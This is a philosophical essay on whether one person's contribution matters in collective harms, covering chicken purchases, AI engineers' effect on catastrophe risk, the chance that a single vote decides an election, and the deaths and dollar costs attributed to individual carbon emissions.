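In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden argues that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. He also thinks that Budolfson's ranchers look insensitive to prices only because Budolfson considers the short term. A rancher who raises as many cattle as the budget allows will have a smaller budget after a bad year. Another rancher may switch to sheep. One purchase is very unlikely to cause either change, but Kagan had already granted that.

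What makes the T-shirt example work, according to Hedden, is that the customer has two pieces of information that shoppers normally lack:

- how many other people will buy, to within a fairly narrow range
- where the thresholds are, once all the buffers have had their effect

A shopper who knows only that buffers exist, or that sales follow some trend, knows little about either. Hedden says that he does not know even roughly how many chickens the world eats in a year, and he doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds in the long run.

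In a footnote, Hedden describes another way the expected effect could vanish. A customer might not know Richard's sales or his threshold, but might know that Richard always sets the threshold well above his expected sales. Sales would then be likely to stay below the threshold, whatever the two numbers were. Hedden sees little reason to believe this of chicken farming, where many independent producers compete and none controls the total.

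People sometimes have the knowledge that Hedden describes. If nobody produced food, everyone would starve, yet a dentist has no duty to take up farming, because we can be confident that the world isn't one farmer short. Hedden agrees with Budolfson that logic alone cannot show that an individual's expected effect always equals the average. They disagree about how much we know in ordinary cases, and Hedden is more convincing about chickens. Budolfson shows that a shopper with enough information could dismiss their effect, but he gives little reason to think that shoppers have that information.

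Expected harm depends on what a person knows, so the same purchase can have a different expected harm for two shoppers. An omniscient shopper would know that almost every purchase has no effect and that a few have a huge one. Someone who knows very little has to use an estimate near the average.

It may not matter much if one person's expected harm is moderately below the average. Nye, Youngman and Williams argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that the strength of a person's reason to contribute is proportional to the expected benefits. On that view, if buying a chicken has an expected effect of 0.68 chickens instead of one, the reason not to buy it is about a third weaker. Hedden observes that even an effect of 0.01 chickens would make the purchase wrong if a chicken's suffering outweighed the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens.

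Hedden thinks the expected-value argument fails in one kind of case, however little people know about what others will do. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many of them flip it, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. One more flip can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so H(k + 1) − H(k) is zero whatever the others do. The telescoping sum doesn't help, because no series of single steps leads from heaven to hell. Hedden thinks consequentialists can accept this, since few people have firm opinions about what to do in such a case. The exception doesn't apply to real industries, because they have finitely many customers and engineers.

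### What if the group can't get through either?

Chappell accepts that buffers can make an individual powerless but doubts that this is a problem for consequentialism. The supposed problem is a mismatch in which each person rightly concludes that their own act is harmless, although they all deplore the result. Let B be the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to overcome the buffer, and C the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If B is greater than C, the willing people can't overcome the buffer even if they all try. The group then has no more reason to act than each individual does, so there is no mismatch. If C is at least as large as B, Chappell argues, the willing people can't justifiably be very confident that the buffer will hold, and each has a real chance of making the difference.

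Suppose Richard would print 5,000 fewer shirts if his monthly sales fell from 15,000 to below 12,000. If only 500 of his customers dislike the waste of paper, he will print as many shirts as before even if they all boycott him. It would be odd to criticise a moral theory for implying that their boycott is pointless.

The other half of the argument is less convincing. Suppose that 5,000 customers care, but each is sure that hardly any of the others will act. Each can then correctly conclude that their own boycott would achieve nothing. They all go on buying and the buffer holds, although together they could have stopped the waste. An individual's expected effect depends on how many others *will* act, but C only counts those who *would* act if morality required it. Chappell's test is very good at identifying cases where nobody could have done anything, but a large and willing group can still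 fail because its members expect each other not to act.

### Release dates, races and chips

In AI development, the closest equivalent to the butcher's order is the decision to release a model. Suppose a company releases a new model once it beats the previous one by some margin on a set of tests. One engineer's improvement is very unlikely to be what gets the model to that margin on a given day, but it still leaves the team with slightly less to do, so the release may come a few hours earlier. If managers have fixed the date months in advance, finishing early may change nothing, and the spare weeks act as a buffer.

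This buffer is less likely than Richard's to absorb the whole effect of one person's contribution. Budolfson had to stipulate that Richard's paper shirts fall apart after a month, because otherwise Richard could carry unsold shirts over and print fewer the next time. A better training method lasts, so if it comes too late for one model, the company can use it in the next and in every model after that.

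Crossing some thresholds could even lower the risk. A company might have a rule against releasing a model above a certain level of capability until it has added stronger protections. An improvement that takes the model over that level could delay the release and lower the risk, making H(k + 1) − H(k) negative for that step. The lower bound that Isaacs and colleagues prove doesn't cover this situation, because they assume that more purchases never lead to fewer chickens.

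A race between companies can either create slack or remove it. If one company is a year ahead, a week's progress by either side probably won't change who gets to a dangerous capability first, or how long the leader feels able to spend on testing. If they are level, a week might decide both. Isaacs and colleagues cite a similar effect of competition among chicken farmers, which keeps the least profitable farms on the edge of closing, so that even a small fall in price can push one of them out. Coxon's fear that a race would force Anthropic to cut corners was a fear of being close to a threshold of this kind. An engineer who believes that the race is tight therefore can't also assume that there is plenty of slack. (The engineer could still argue that a rival would make the same advance anyway, but that is an appeal to pre-emption, not to buffers.)

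A shortage of computing power limits a company the way permits limit how many cattle the ranchers can graze. If the company has more promising ideas than chips to test them on, another good idea only lengthens the queue. This is a reasonable excuse for some engineers but a poor one for those who make training more efficient. An engineer who finds a way to train the same model with 1% less computation has in effect made each permit cover slightly more cattle. A legal limit on the computation in a training run is also a poor excuse for these engineers, since better methods let a company build a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

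By Hedden's standard, engineers know much less than Richard's customers do. Richard had years of sales figures and a threshold he had chosen himself. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to show how much progress is safe, and nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause one. Developers could recreate Richard's situation if they found roughly where that level was and deliberately stayed far below it. But while they are racing to build the most capable model, an engineer has no good reason to believe they are staying that far below it.

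Given this ignorance, we can't simply assume that an engineer's expected harm equals the average, because we have no estimate for AI comparable to the figure of 0.76. Economists can observe how farmers respond when demand for chicken changes, but nobody has observed what happens to the risk of catastrophe when a thousand engineers stop work. If the risk would fall substantially, those departures must matter on average, and an engineer with no special information has little reason to think that their own would matter far less than the others. If the risk would hardly fall at all, perhaps because chips limit how fast AI advances, then all thousand engineers together could also say that their work makes little difference.

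## Why might a single vote count?

Elections are easier to analyse than chicken farming or AI development because everyone knows where the threshold is, so a voter only has to guess how everyone else will vote. Even so, published estimates of the chance that one vote decides a large election differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, because they rest on different assumptions about how much a voter knows.

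### Three models of one election

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, imagines an election between Daisy and Donald. With a million other voters, one more vote for Daisy matters only if the others split exactly evenly.

The simplest model treats each of the other voters as a fair coin. With n other voters, the probability of a tie is about √(2/πn), which is 1 in 1,250 for a million. This is surprisingly high because the standard deviation of the vote total is only 500 votes. Daisy will almost certainly get between 499,000 and 501,000, and a tie is the most likely single result in that range.

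Now suppose Daisy is slightly ahead, and each person votes for her with a fixed probability of 0.51. She should get about 510,000 votes, still with a standard deviation of about 500, so a tie is 20 standard deviations away. To get the probability of a tie, we multiply the earlier figure by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(n/2), or 0.9996 to the power of 500,000, which gives about 10^−90.

A third model adds uncertainty about the 51% itself. Daisy's expected share might follow a bell curve with a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as if someone picked a coin at random from a bag of slightly different coins and then tossed it a million times. The tosses themselves add negligible variation. The height of the curve at 50% is about 17.6, and neighbouring results are a millionth apart, so the probability of a tie is about 17.6/1,000,000, or 1 in 57,000.

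| Model | Chance that the others tie | Chance that Donald wins without the extra vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 in 1,250 | about 50% |
| Fixed probability of 0.51 | 10^−90 | about 3 × 10^−89 |
| Uncertain share, averaging 51% | 1 in 57,000 | 31% |

The last column shows that the second model makes an upset almost impossible, even though candidates who trail by two points in the polls often win. The model assumes that the forecast of 51% is exactly right and that voters decide independently of each other. But a pollster can miss a whole group of people, and a scandal can move thousands of votes in the same direction. The fair-coin model has the same fault, except that its narrow peak is exactly at a tie. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023) observes in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that whoever uses such a model chooses where to put the peak, and that this choice determines the answer.

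In the second model, the voter is in the same position as Richard's T-shirt customers, who knew that sales would stay far below his threshold. Budolfson compares their situation to elections in which people have very reliable information about a candidate's lead, though he concedes in a note that voters arguably don't have information that good.

The philosopher Jason Brennan used the second model in a well-known argument that voting to change the outcome is futile. He supposed that a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public and that each of 122 million voters had a 50.5% chance of supporting her, which made the expected value of a vote for her $4.77 × 10^−2650. Barnett points out that the same calculation with 50% instead of 50.5% gives more than a million dollars. With 50.5%, the opponent's chance of winning is about that of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times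 in a row. If the expected share instead varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the third model, a vote is worth about $2,600.

Ord also gives a real counterexample to such tiny estimates. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on one district, where the vote was tied. One more vote there for either party would have decided who controlled the house.

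### Why a large population can make up for a small chance

Derek Parfit sketched the case for voting on these grounds in *Reasons and Persons*. The chance of deciding a national election is tiny, but the result affects the whole nation. Suppose that Daisy's victory would benefit each of n people by an average of b dollars, a total of b × n. In the third model, the chance of a tie is 17.6/n. Breaking a tie is worth only half the total benefit, because officials would otherwise toss a coin and Daisy might win anyway. The expected benefit of a vote for her is therefore

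½ × (b × n) × (17.6/n) = 8.8 × b.

The size of the population cancels out. If Daisy's victory is worth $100 to the average person, a vote for her is worth $880 to the public, whether a million people live there or a hundred million. (With fair coins, a vote would become *more* valuable as the population grew, because the chance of a tie falls only with the square root of n.)

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a bell curve. His argument requires that the average benefit per person be more than twice what the voter loses by voting, and that the chance of being decisive be at least one divided by the number of citizens. To support the first condition, he notes that the US government collects about $10,000 in tax per citizen each year. A president who spent that money 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen, far more than most people lose by voting.

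The second condition follows from fairly modest assumptions about how forecasts go wrong. Suppose that Donald has at least a 10% chance of an upset, and that at least half of all upsets are by less than ten percentage points. Daisy then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. With a million other voters, that range contains about 50,000 possible results. A tie is the closest of these to the forecast, so it should be at least as likely as any of the others. Its probability is therefore at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million. Barnett found twelve US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the leader in the polls lost, and only one of those leaders lost by more than ten points.

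Ord needs only the assumption that the probability curve for a candidate's vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the curve then rises all the way to the centre, and that side contains at least the underdog's chance of winning. Even if this probability is spread evenly over the n/2 results on that side, the chance of a tie is at least

2 × (the underdog's chance of winning) ÷ n.

If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, a voter among a million others therefore has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive. The actual chance may be much higher than this minimum. In the third model, for instance, the minimum is about 1 in 1.6 million, but the actual chance is 1 in 57,000.

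Both arguments can fail if the curve has two peaks. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, describe a religious guru whose followers make up 4% of voters. Daisy gets about 52% of the vote if the guru tells them to vote for her, and about 48% if he changes his mind. A tie is then less likely than either a clear win or a clear loss. The possibility of a terrorist attack just before polling day could have the same effect, as could uncertainty about whether pollsters have corrected a mistake.

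This matters only if the forecast is otherwise very accurate. If the result will be near 52% or near 48%, with a standard deviation of 1 point around each, a tie among a million voters still has a probability of about 1 in 185,000. With a standard deviation of half a point, the probability drops to 1 in 37 million, which would undermine Barnett's case. Liron and Enoch say they don't know how often such elections occur, and few voters can predict a result to within half a point even when they know what the guru will say.

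### What are the chances in a real election?

In American presidential elections, most states give all their electoral votes to whoever wins the state, so a voter can decide the result in their own state and still not affect who becomes president. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, therefore multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would decide the election by the probability that the state would be tied if they did. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they estimated that a single vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average nationally.

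Later estimates for the closest states are higher, at about 1 in a million for New Hampshire and Colorado in 2016 and about 1 in 3 million for Pennsylvania in 2024. In the safest states in 2016, the chance was around 1 in a billion or less.

If the better candidate in 2008 was worth $100 to each of about 300 million Americans, an average vote for that candidate was worth ½ × $30 billion ÷ 60 million = $250. In New Mexico it was worth $1,500. Where the chance of a decisive vote is one in a billion, a vote is worth $15, which may not make up for an hour in a queue. The argument therefore doesn't give everyone a good reason to vote. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) claims only that voting can be rational when the stakes are high and the race looks close, and adds that the chance of a tie in California is far below one divided by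 the number of voters there.

A single vote can help to trigger a recount or to win one. This answers the common objection that no single vote could decide a large election because lawyers would demand a recount if it were that close. Suppose that officials recount whenever the margin is under 1,000 votes, and that Daisy's chance of winning rises evenly from zero when she is 1,000 behind to certainty when she is 1,000 ahead. One more vote for her then adds only 1/2,000 to her chance. But with an even number of other voters, there are about 1,000 possible margins in that range, and 1,000 × 1/2,000 = ½. When only an exact tie mattered, a vote added the same ½ at a single margin. Since the 1,000 margins are all about equally likely, the vote's expected effect is about the same in both cases.

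Jason Brennan also objects, with Christopher Freiman, that voters may not know which candidate is better. This objection doesn't depend on the chance of a tie. If someone is only 55% sure that Daisy is better, and Donald would be better by the same amount if they are wrong, their vote is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 times as much as if they were certain. The $880 vote is now worth $88, and if they are less than 50% sure, it does expected harm. Barnett deals with this by considering only well-informed citizens. That is reasonable for his purpose, but his argument doesn't show that poorly informed people should vote unless they first find out more.

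### Can a vote cause a victory that didn't need it?

Most winning candidates would have won without any one supporter's vote. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999), in *Why Citizens Should Vote*, argues that their supporters nevertheless share responsibility for the victory. He discusses ten people who push a stuck car when five would have been enough. This is overdetermination, meaning that people contribute more than the result needs. No single person was necessary, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody's pushing moved the car.

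Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord illustrate this in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) with an election in which one candidate gets 6,000 votes and the other 3,999. Any 4,000 of the winner's votes would have been just enough to win, and each of the 6,000 belongs to some such group. On Goldman's view, each is therefore a partial cause of the victory. The political theorist Richard Tuck has a stricter version, in which only the 4,000 votes that actually settled the result were causes, for example because officials counted them first. A supporter who doesn't know the order of counting then has a two in three chance (4,000/6,000) of having been a cause.

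Goldman's view fits many judgments about blame. Geoffrey Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and pleads that Hitler would have done just as well without that vote. They think the plea should not move us.

It is less useful to someone deciding what to do. Suppose Daisy is expected to win with 60% of the vote, and one of her supporters could do the community some real but modest good by leaving town on election day. Geoffrey Brennan and Sayre-McCord think the supporter should obviously go. By staying to vote, the supporter would very likely be a cause of Daisy's victory, but Daisy will almost certainly win anyway.

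Their other example has seven coastguards and two distress calls. A large rescue boat needs a crew of six and can save 140 people from a ship. A small one needs a crew of one and can save one more person. If six take the large boat and one takes the small boat, all 141 survive. But a coastguard who wants the most credit might join the large boat as an unnecessary seventh member, since a seventh of the credit for 140 lives is 20 lives, while the small boat offers credit for only one. The person the small boat could have saved would then drown.

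Goldman suggests in a note that a voter could count being a partial cause as one of the good results of voting. This makes voting rational for anyone who cares enough about being a cause, but it doesn't explain why they should care. Chappell raises this doubt in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015). He accepts that unnecessary votes are causes in Goldman's sense but questions whether being such a cause matters morally. Goldman's suggestion also gives people who want to be causes a reason to vote for whichever candidate is going to win.

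### How strong is the reason to join in?

The coastguards need to know whether they have more reason to help with the large rescue than with the small one. Nye and colleagues think philosophers have neglected such comparisons, because philosophers usually ask only whether a person should contribute to a good cause or please themselves. An activist, however, typically has to choose between several good causes.

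Nye and colleagues test theories on a volunteer who can work for a candidate for governor with a commanding lead and plenty of helpers, or for a candidate in a close local race who has few. Suppose the candidate for governor would do ten times as much good by winning, but the volunteer's work would raise that candidate's chance by one in a million and the local candidate's by one in a thousand. Working for the local candidate would then do 100 times as much expected good. A theory that measures the volunteer's reason to help by what the *group* is likely to achieve implies that they should work for the candidate for governor, who already has enough help. Nye and colleagues therefore require a person's reason to contribute to be proportional to the expected benefits of their *own* contribution.

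Expected value meets this demand automatically, since it measures a reason by exactly those benefits. The demand is harder to meet for theories meant to replace expected value. Julia Nefsky finds it implausible that the main reason to vote is the tiny chance of a tie. On her view, an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might otherwise fail to occur partly because too few people acted that way. If a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, a vote for that candidate has a 50% chance of helping. She also suggests that the reason to act is stronger when more is at stake, the act plays a larger causal role, and the outcome is more "up in the air".

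Nye and colleagues reply with the example of a worker who wants to help form a union and must choose between two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers. Exactly three of its workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and none will if it fails, so an extra organiser would make no difference in either case. The night shift needs four, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others there to join. Success is equally uncertain on both shifts, but the worker can affect it only on the night shift.

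Nefsky could accept this and keep her idea of helping. Nye and colleagues suggest that she measure how *much* an act helps by how easily it could have made a difference. A vote would then have a 50% chance of helping a little, and the strength of the reason to vote would match the expected benefit. Some people may find this a more appealing reason to vote than a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the election, although the two reasons would never lead to different choices.

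They make this argument about what a person should do next. They allow that when we judge afterwards how responsible someone was, our intuitions may be torn between how much difference the act could have made and how much it contributed to the result. Someone who voted for Hitler in a district he was certain to win might have had almost no chance of affecting the outcome, and still have been as much a part of his victory as any other supporter.

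## How much harm do one person's carbon emissions do?

Unlike an election, the climate may have millions of thresholds, such as the temperature at which a heatwave kills one particular person, and nobody knows where any of them is. The usual example of a small contribution to climate change comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), in which someone drives a fuel-inefficient car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong examines a series of moral principles and concludes that no defensible principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions.

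In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the driver again. They reject the objections that the drive shows a vice, causes harm, has bad expected results or uses more than a fair share of the world's emissions. Their case against the harm objection relies on the "fiendish complexity" of the paths that lead from one car's exhaust to a storm or a drought. They allow that staying at home may well be better or more virtuous, and deny only that morality requires it (in a passage quoted by Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018).

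### What does a little more carbon dioxide do?

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to mix around the whole globe, so it hardly matters where someone emits it. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* explains that warming depends mainly on the total that people have emitted, and much less on how they spread it over the years. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by very roughly half a degree. If the Sunday drive burns five litres of petrol, it releases about 12 kilograms, which adds about six million-billionths of a degree.

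Even so small a change could hurt someone, because the warming reaches billions of people and lasts for centuries. In that time, people will very often be close to dying of heat, losing a crop or being flooded, and the drive makes each of these harms very slightly more likely. This resembles a small dose of radiation, except that nobody can calculate the climate risk from first principles. Researchers have to estimate it, and they have done so in quite different ways.

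*Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall, 2011) describes and criticises an early attempt to answer this question, made by the philosopher John Nolt in 2011. Nolt estimated that an average American born in 1960 would be responsible for one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases that contribute to climate change by 2040. If climate change kills two billion people, or makes them suffer severely, over the next thousand years, that share of the harm is the suffering or death of one person, and Nolt held the average American responsible for it.

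Nolt calculates an average harm, and Kawall objects to this with a thought experiment. An evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. The two options are equally harmful by Nolt's arithmetic, although the second would probably hurt nobody.

Kawall is right about the poison, but the analogy leaves out everyone else's emissions, as Kawall concedes in a note. The two billion people in the climate case are exposed to those too. If other people's emissions have already brought many of them close to a lethal dose, a tiny addition could well kill one of them. The harm one person does depends, as with chickens, on how steeply total harm is rising at the world's current level of emissions.

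### The mortality cost of carbon

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimates that steepness. The mortality cost of carbon is the number of people who die because of one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a computer model of the world economy and climate up to 2100. In the main scenario, the planet ends up 4.1 °C warmer than before industrialisation.
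2. Run it again with some extra carbon dioxide in 2020, which makes every later year very slightly warmer.
3. Convert both sets of temperatures into deaths, using a curve based on published studies of temperature and mortality.
4. Subtract the first number of deaths from the second and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

An extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 226 deaths, or 0.000226 per tonne. An average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, which causes 0.29 deaths (1,276 × 0.000226). The figure is 0.03 for an average Indian and 0.08 for an average person worldwide. These figures are calculated as if each person released a lifetime's emissions in 2020, and they include only deaths from temperature, not those from floods or famines.

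Most of the 226 deaths come late in the century, because the same extra emissions do far more harm in a hotter world. The extra million tonnes kills five people between 2046 and 2050, when the world is about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it is about 4 °C warmer. In the model, climate change causes about 100,000 deaths a year when warming is below 2 °C and more than four million at 4 °C.

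The result is most sensitive to that curve. With Bressler's high estimate of how temperature affects mortality, an American's lifetime emissions cause 0.87 deaths. With the low estimate, they prevent 0.22, presumably because milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill. The expected harm is positive because the central estimate is, but the data don't rule out a small reduction in temperature deaths before 2100.

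The harm done by a tonne also depends on how much other people emit. If governments hold warming to 2.4 °C, Bressler's figure for a tonne falls by about half. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* reports a similar drop, from $36.60 of mortality damage per tonne if emissions stay high to $17.10 if they are moderate. On these estimates, a tonne does about twice as much harm if everybody else carries on as before, which is when people often say there is no point in cutting their own emissions.

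*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) updates the estimate with a newer model that runs to 2300. In this model, 7,309 tonnes of emissions cause one death if people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer. That is as much as 5.7 Americans emit in their lifetimes. If people stay as vulnerable as they are today, 2,542 tonnes cause one death, which is the lifetime emissions of two Americans. An average American therefore causes between 0.17 and 0.5 deaths, depending on that assumption. About 83% of the victims live in poorer countries, and only 2% in the Western Hemisphere.

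### Hours of life and dollars

The philosopher John Broome measures the harm in lost time. In *Utilitarianism and climate change* (2023), he calculates from the published results of a large study of climate and mortality that a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total. At that rate, the 560 tonnes that a typical European emits in a lifetime shorten other people's lives by three months, and the Sunday drive shortens them by just under three minutes. Broome calls the result very rough. It is at least compatible with Bressler's newer figure of one death per 7,309 tonnes. At four hours per tonne, each death would represent a little over three years of lost life, which is plausible because heat mostly kills people who are already old or frail.

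An earlier estimate by Broome depends heavily on how strongly the world responds to climate change. According to the summary in his *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, an average American's emissions shorten lives by six or seven years if the response is very weak, but by about half a year if it is moderately strong.

Economists usually convert all the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide into money and call it the social cost of carbon. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* estimates it at $66, using a model called DICE-2023. Broome uses a figure of $185 but thinks it is probably much too low, because it leaves out harm to animals and the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation, and counts a death in a poor country for less than a death in a rich one.

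Bressler's 2025 paper shows how much that last choice matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a life in proportion to the average income of the country where the person dies, which puts the cost of a tonne at $237. If a dollar counts for more when a poor person loses it, the same tonne, with the same victims, costs $3,567. Giving extra priority to the worst off raises this to $11,839, 50 times the agency's figure.

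Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) estimate that taking one long-haul flight a year for the past decade will cause about $25,000 of damage by 2100, with a range of $6,000 to $77,000. They put the social cost of carbon at about $1,013 per tonne, according to Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*. This figure is high partly because the damage builds up over decades. A tonne emitted in 1990 had done about $180 of damage by 2020, and they expect it to do another $1,840 by 2100.

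Multiplying these figures by 12 kilograms and by 1,276 tonnes gives the cost of the drive and of an American lifetime:

| Estimate | Per tonne | Sunday drive | American lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | $66 | $0.79 | $84,000 |
| Broome | $185 | $2.22 | $236,000 |
| Bressler, US agency's method | $237 | $2.84 | $302,000 |
| Burke and colleagues | $1,013 | $12.16 | $1.3 million |
| Bressler, weighted by income | $3,567 | $42.80 | $4.6 million |

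Venkatesh reports that in 2019 Broome put the expected harm of such a drive at $1. Even a committed consequentialist might accept that harm, because the drive does more good than harm if the driver enjoys the afternoon more than other people would mind losing a dollar between them. So a small positive figure implies that the drive is not harmless, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The figure in the bottom row, or the harm from a lifetime of such choices, is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm strangers for fun may object even to a dollar of harm.

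### Which way will the weather go?

Broome's $1 figure comes from *Against Denialism* (2019), a reply to philosophers he calls "individual denialists", who claim that one person's emissions do no harm. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) sets out Broome's argument in detail before arguing against it.

As with the 10,000 engineers, part of the reply is that if each emission did exactly zero harm, all of them together would do none. The other part is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance grows until the weather everywhere is different. Broome infers that if you take the drive, typhoons will form at different times and places a few decades from now and cholera will break out in different towns, killing some people who would have lived and sparing others who would have died. In his view, the drive is certain to make a difference, but it is about as likely to do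 good overall as harm.

Chaos does not make the estimates worthless, because its effect is separate from that of warming. Imagine that a dealer gives everyone in a city a card from an enormous deck, and that some of the cards are fatal. Reshuffling the deck changes who dies but not the expected number of deaths. Replacing a harmless card with a fatal one raises that number, even if nobody can ever tell whose death it caused. The drive reshuffles the weather and also very slightly raises the expected harm. Climate scientists can measure the second effect by running their simulations many times, so that the chaotic variation averages out.

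If the causal path from a car's exhaust to a typhoon is too complex to trace, nobody can trace it far enough to know that the drive is harmless. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks on what grounds denialists can claim to know that individuals cause no climate harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could instead appeal to another of their suggestions, which Bakshi mentions, that climate change is an emergent property, one that belongs to the mass of gas as a whole, as wetness belongs to water but not to a single molecule. But a property of the whole can still vary with the number of parts, and the planet's temperature varies with the amount of greenhouse gas.

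Bakshi objects that staying at home reshuffles the weather too, so the same argument would show that staying at home does expected harm. That would follow if the argument rested on chaos alone, but Broome's expected harm comes from the extra warming, and staying at home doesn't add any. Bakshi's objection does show that the typhoons contribute nothing to the $1. They rebut the claim that a drive makes no difference, but they give no reason to expect the difference to be bad.

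Bakshi also argues that Broome would have to condemn breathing, since a person exhales about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. The usual answer is that this carbon came from plants, which had recently taken it out of the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer because Broome counts only expected harm. But a cycle that adds no net carbon to the air causes no expected warming, so Broome seems able to use it. Even if all that carbon came from oil, a day's breathing would do about 19 cents of damage at $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and most people would think breathing was worth that much harm.

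Bakshi's best objection is to how the social cost of carbon is calculated. PAGE, a well-known model, adds a billion tonnes of carbon and divides the resulting damage by a billion. This assumes that each tonne does harm, but a denialist can accept that a billion tonnes is harmful and still deny that any single tonne is.

The reasoning that Isaacs and colleagues applied to chickens also helps with carbon emissions. A billion tonnes of carbon is only about five weeks of the world's present emissions. Nobody can predict the century's total to within five weeks' worth, or say where in such a range the harmful thresholds lie. A driver therefore has no reason to think that their own tonne is much less likely to cross a threshold than the other tonnes in the same billion. This argument requires only a very weak assumption about what drivers know.

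### Do other people emit what you save?

The social cost of carbon measures the harm from an extra tonne *in the atmosphere*. If one person burns a tonne less, somebody else may burn more, so the atmosphere may not end up with a tonne less. Venkatesh argues that Broome's estimate is therefore too high, and describes two ways in which other people's emissions could offset one person's reduction.

Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a fixed number of permits, and firms must hold one for every tonne they emit. If you cancel a flight, the airline needs slightly fewer permits. A steelworks can buy the spare ones and emit what the airline would have emitted. This is a case of pre-emption, in which cancelling would leave total emissions unchanged, however much harm a tonne does.

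Fossil fuels are also finite. If people are going to burn all the oil that can be extracted, a driver who uses less petrol only leaves more for someone else to burn.

Neither mechanism is likely to cancel the whole effect, as Venkatesh admits. Many emissions need no permit, and people will probably leave some fossil fuel in the ground. If others end up emitting 60% of whatever a driver saves, a drive that would otherwise do $1 of expected harm does 40 cents' worth. Broome notes that delaying emissions makes little difference to how warm the planet eventually gets, but it can still help by giving people longer to adapt. Someone who wants to be sure of reducing total emissions under a cap can buy permits and never use them, as some environmentalists do.

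Budolfson argues, against both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong, that nobody has to make a sacrifice they *know* to be futile. Under a tight, permanent cap on all emissions, a driver could know that driving less is futile, because other people would emit the amount saved. In most places, a driver can know only that other people's emissions will offset some of the savings.

### Can you pay to cancel the harm?

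Broome recommends offsetting, which means paying someone to reduce emissions elsewhere by as much as you have emitted. A company might use the money to supply efficient stoves to households that would otherwise burn more wood. In 2023, Broome put the price of reliable offsets at about $10 a tonne. At that price, offsetting the Sunday drive would cost 12 cents, and a European could offset a lifetime's emissions for $5,600.

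If offsetting works, people can't excuse their emissions by saying that avoiding them would demand too much. Kawall points out that an American who tried to emit almost nothing might have to give up their job and their health care, and could suffer as much as the person they were trying to protect. Few people could say the same about paying a few thousand dollars over a lifetime. Denialists, who think one person's emissions do no harm, must also accept that preventing those emissions does no good, which makes the stoves a waste of money as far as the climate goes.

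Whether offsetting works depends partly on the scheme, and Broome accepts that some are less reliable than others. A household might have bought a better stove anyway, in which case paying for it prevents no emissions. Burke and colleagues found that the longer after an emission carbon is removed from the air, the less of the damage its removal prevents.

Bakshi raises a problem that would remain even if offsetting worked perfectly. Broome says that offsetting lets people avoid harming others and so fulfil a duty of justice. But if the drive sets off a different sequence of typhoons, the stoves set off yet another instead of restoring the original, and people may still die who would have lived if the driver had stayed at home and bought nothing. This is no objection for someone who cares about total expected harm, because offsetting brings the expected warming back to zero. It is a more serious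 objection if the duty is not to harm particular people. Broome would have to say that justice, too, is about expected harm, and that nobody can complain about a change that was as likely to save them as to kill them.

A utilitarian has a different reason not to buy offsets. On Broome's figures, spending $10 to prevent a tonne of emissions saves about four hours of life, while giving it to a good malaria charity saves more than 500. Broome therefore concludes that utilitarianism hardly requires individuals to cut their emissions, unless they can do so at almost no cost or would otherwise spend the money on something less useful. People who offset their emissions instead of giving to the charity must think they have a special duty not to cause harm themselves, which they can't discharge by doing more good elsewhere.

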